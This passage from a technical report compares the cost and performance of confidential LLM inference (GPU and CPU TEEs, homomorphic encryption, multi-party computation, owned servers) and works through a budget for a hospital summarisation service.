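Protection can also make a service reach its limit sooner. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found that their larger model could complete 0.84 requests per second with protection and 1.01 without it. At 32 simultaneous requests, the protected service had reached capacity, and the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for the unprotected one. The researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point. A developer who tests a service only under light load could easily buy too little capacity.

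A model can run in a TEE on the main processor, without a GPU. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on Intel processors. Overall, they report that protection reduced throughput by under 10% and increased latency, the time to produce each token, by under 20%. TDX overheads were higher, at 12% to 24%, when a model used two processors at once. Part of TDX's overhead comes from the virtual machine, which added 2% to 5% even without protection. Cloud customers usually incur that part anyway.

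These percentages compare a protected processor with an unprotected one, and both are much slower than a GPU. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that a small language model ran about 13 times slower on an unprotected processor than on an unprotected GPU, and about 14 times slower under TDX. Chrapek and colleagues found that processors can still be cheaper for some workloads. But *LLMs in Cloud* concludes that models with 70 billion weights need GPU TEEs, because processors cannot read memory fast enough.

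None of these studies measured a workload spread over several machines, so they give no figure that a developer could use to budget for training on hundreds of confidential GPUs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) examined training on several H100s, but it emulated the encryption between them. Large training runs need many servers, which normally let a network card read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this, so data must travel from the GPU through the processors at both ends and cross the slow encrypted link twice. A newer standard, TDISP, could let the network card and GPU communicate directly inside the protected area, but it was not yet available on their system.

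### Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation

Cryptography can hide prompts from the provider without a TEE, but it is far slower. The table gives recent timings for language models. A "pass" is one run of the whole model, which is the work needed to produce one token.

| Method | Model | Measured time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (Fan and colleagues) | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 366 seconds for one pass over 128 tokens | One H100; the server can read the weights |
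| Homomorphic encryption (Kanpak and Unat) | GPT-2 small | 544 seconds per new token | One H100, after 4,630 seconds to process the prompt |
| Multi-party computation (Ma and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 10.6 seconds for one pass over 64 tokens | Two servers that do not collude, plus 160 GB of single-use keys |
| Multi-party computation (PUMA, in Das and colleagues) | Llama, 7 billion weights | 164 seconds per additional token | Three servers on a fast local network |

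The rows are not a ranking. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) compared 62 such systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had been tested under comparable conditions. Even the figure for PUMA varies between papers. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts it at about five minutes per token, while Das and colleagues exclude prompt-processing time.

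The systems also offer different protection. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, assume an honest-but-curious server. The server receives the prompt only in encrypted form but holds the weights unencrypted, so this system would protect the hospital but not the developer. A malicious server could also run a cheaper model without the hospital's knowledge.

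In most systems that run language models under encryption, the customer's computer has to decrypt and return something after every token. The system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) chooses each token under encryption, so the customer can send a prompt and go offline. Kanpak and Unat cut the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544 for GPT-2 small, a model that is tiny by current standards. More hardware does not necessarily help. According to *TurboFHE* (2026), an earlier system ran slower on eight GPUs than on four because the links between them were too slow.

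The system in *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) is much faster because two servers share the work and prepare random keys in advance. But each set of keys works only once, and network delay adds to the time. For BERT-base, a much smaller model, the researchers measured 1.1 seconds and estimated 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one.

The largest model in Das and colleagues' survey to run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. They estimate that a 70-billion-weight model would take about 115 seconds per token with the fastest method, compared with tens of milliseconds unprotected. At 115 seconds per token, a 1,000-token discharge summary would take 32 hours. The method would also need about 1.4 terabytes of fresh keys for each token. If an ordinary GPU wrote the same summary in 20 seconds, a badly configured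 TEE that ran 39% slower would take about 33 seconds.

Cryptography remains practical for smaller calculations. Two hospitals that want only the sum of their patient counts can use secret sharing with no noticeable delay.

### Owning the machines

Another way to remove the cloud company is for the workload's owner to buy its own server. Whether this saves money depends mostly on how many GPUs the owner can keep busy. Suppose renting a B200 costs $5 an hour, or $43,800 a year. An eight-GPU server costs $500,000, lasts four years, and needs $75,000 a year for power, space and maintenance. Owning it costs $200,000 a year, about the same as renting 4.6 GPUs around the clock. These figures are illustrative, but the same pattern holds at other prices. A hospital that needs two GPUs would pay more than twice as much to own the server as to rent them, while a developer that needs eight would pay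 much less to own it.

Ownership also changes who has to trust whom. If the hospital buys the server, its own administrators can copy the developer's weights, and the developer may want a TEE to stop them. If the developer buys it, the hospital no longer has to trust the cloud company but still has to trust the developer. The owner must also guard the building and replace failed parts, which a small organisation may do less well than a large cloud company.

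### Costs outside the benchmarks

Confidential mode makes programs harder to improve because it restricts measurement tools, which can leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's main profiling tool stops tracing work inside the GPU, and that its timers can return negative values. Software that uses those timers to choose the fastest way to run a calculation may choose badly. Engineers can turn on debug mode to see more, but then the GPU no longer gives the protection the customer is paying for, so they have to reproduce any fault on a test machine with invented data.

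Responding to a break-in becomes harder too. Investigators often copy a machine's memory to find out what an intruder did, but systems like Schambach and colleagues' block this. If a summary contains a wrong dose, the developer may be unable to look up the prompt that caused it. The hospital would have to keep its own copy and decide whether to share it. The team therefore has to decide before an incident which events the TEE may report, and check that those reports contain no patient data.

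Monitoring for abuse raises the same conflict. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference could make misuse of a model harder to detect. They suggest verifying users' identities, limiting the number of requests per user, and checking outputs where the service reveals them. A developer could also run an automatic filter inside the TEE, but the filter would take processing time and add to the code that the hospital has to trust. It also could not satisfy a rule that requires human review, such as Anthropic's condition for using Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, unless the TEE released some conversations to reviewers.

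Key management adds a way for the service to fail. If the key service is down, a restarted TEE cannot decrypt its weights. If the only copy of a key is lost, the data it protects cannot be recovered. A backup reduces that risk but gives attackers another copy to steal.

Software updates also take more work. For each release, the developer must produce a build that others can reproduce, wait for them to check it, and add its measurement to the key policy. Firmware updates can be more urgent, as AMD's repeated fixes for SEV-SNP show, and a service that cannot stop needs spare machines during each update. Restarts can also be slow. Yin and Wang found that standard software took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model, while a loader designed for confidential mode took 8.4 seconds.

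Finally, the customer has fewer machines to choose from. The hospital's 70-billion-weight model would normally run on two H100s. When Wang and colleagues ran their tests, Google Cloud's confidential H100 service required a machine type with only one GPU. Hopper's protected multi-GPU mode would assign all eight GPUs in a server to one customer, four times as many as the model needs. To fit the model on a single H100, the developer could store each weight in one byte instead of two, but this would leave only 10 gigabytes for everything else and might reduce the model's accuracy.

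Blackwell hardware eases this problem. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the whole 140-gigabyte model. Providers can also divide a B300 server into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang warn that customers cannot yet use attestation to check how the provider has configured the switches between those groups.

### A budget for the hospital

Suppose the hospital discharges 200 patients a day. Each record has about 4,000 tokens and each summary 1,000. The developer rents B200s at the assumed price of $5 an hour, and one GPU produces 500 tokens per second when it handles many requests together.

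The hospital needs 200,000 tokens a day, which takes one GPU less than seven minutes. A 39% loss of throughput would raise this to 11 minutes. The developer rents two GPUs for reliability, at $87,600 a year, with or without a TEE, so the slowdown adds nothing to the rent. The TEE might require half an engineer's time, at $100,000 a year, and an outside security review, at $50,000. Together, these would add about $2.05 to each of the 73,000 summaries produced a year.

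If the developer serves 500 such hospitals and a fifth of each day's requests arrive in the busiest hour, the service must produce about 5,560 tokens per second during that hour. The table shows how many GPUs this requires, not counting spares. The 6.5% loss comes from Asad and Grunseid's test of a 72-billion-weight model with almost the same prompt and reply lengths. The larger losses come from tests of smaller models and serve as cautious estimates.

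| Configuration | Tokens per second per GPU | GPUs needed | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No TEE | 500 | 12 | $525,600 |
| TEE with patched software (6.5% loss) | 468 | 12 | $525,600 |
| TEE with Wang and colleagues' larger loss (17.5%) | 413 | 14 | $613,200 |
| TEE with unpatched software (38.9% loss) | 306 | 19 | $832,200 |

If the larger service needs twice as much engineering and review, that work costs $300,000 a year. Two more GPUs to make up for the 17.5% loss bring the extra cost of the TEE to $387,600, or about one cent for each of the 36.5 million summaries. With unpatched software, it would be about 1.7 cents. Sharing the service makes protection affordable for a single hospital, but the hospital then also relies on the developer's program to keep its records separate from those of the other 499 hospitals.
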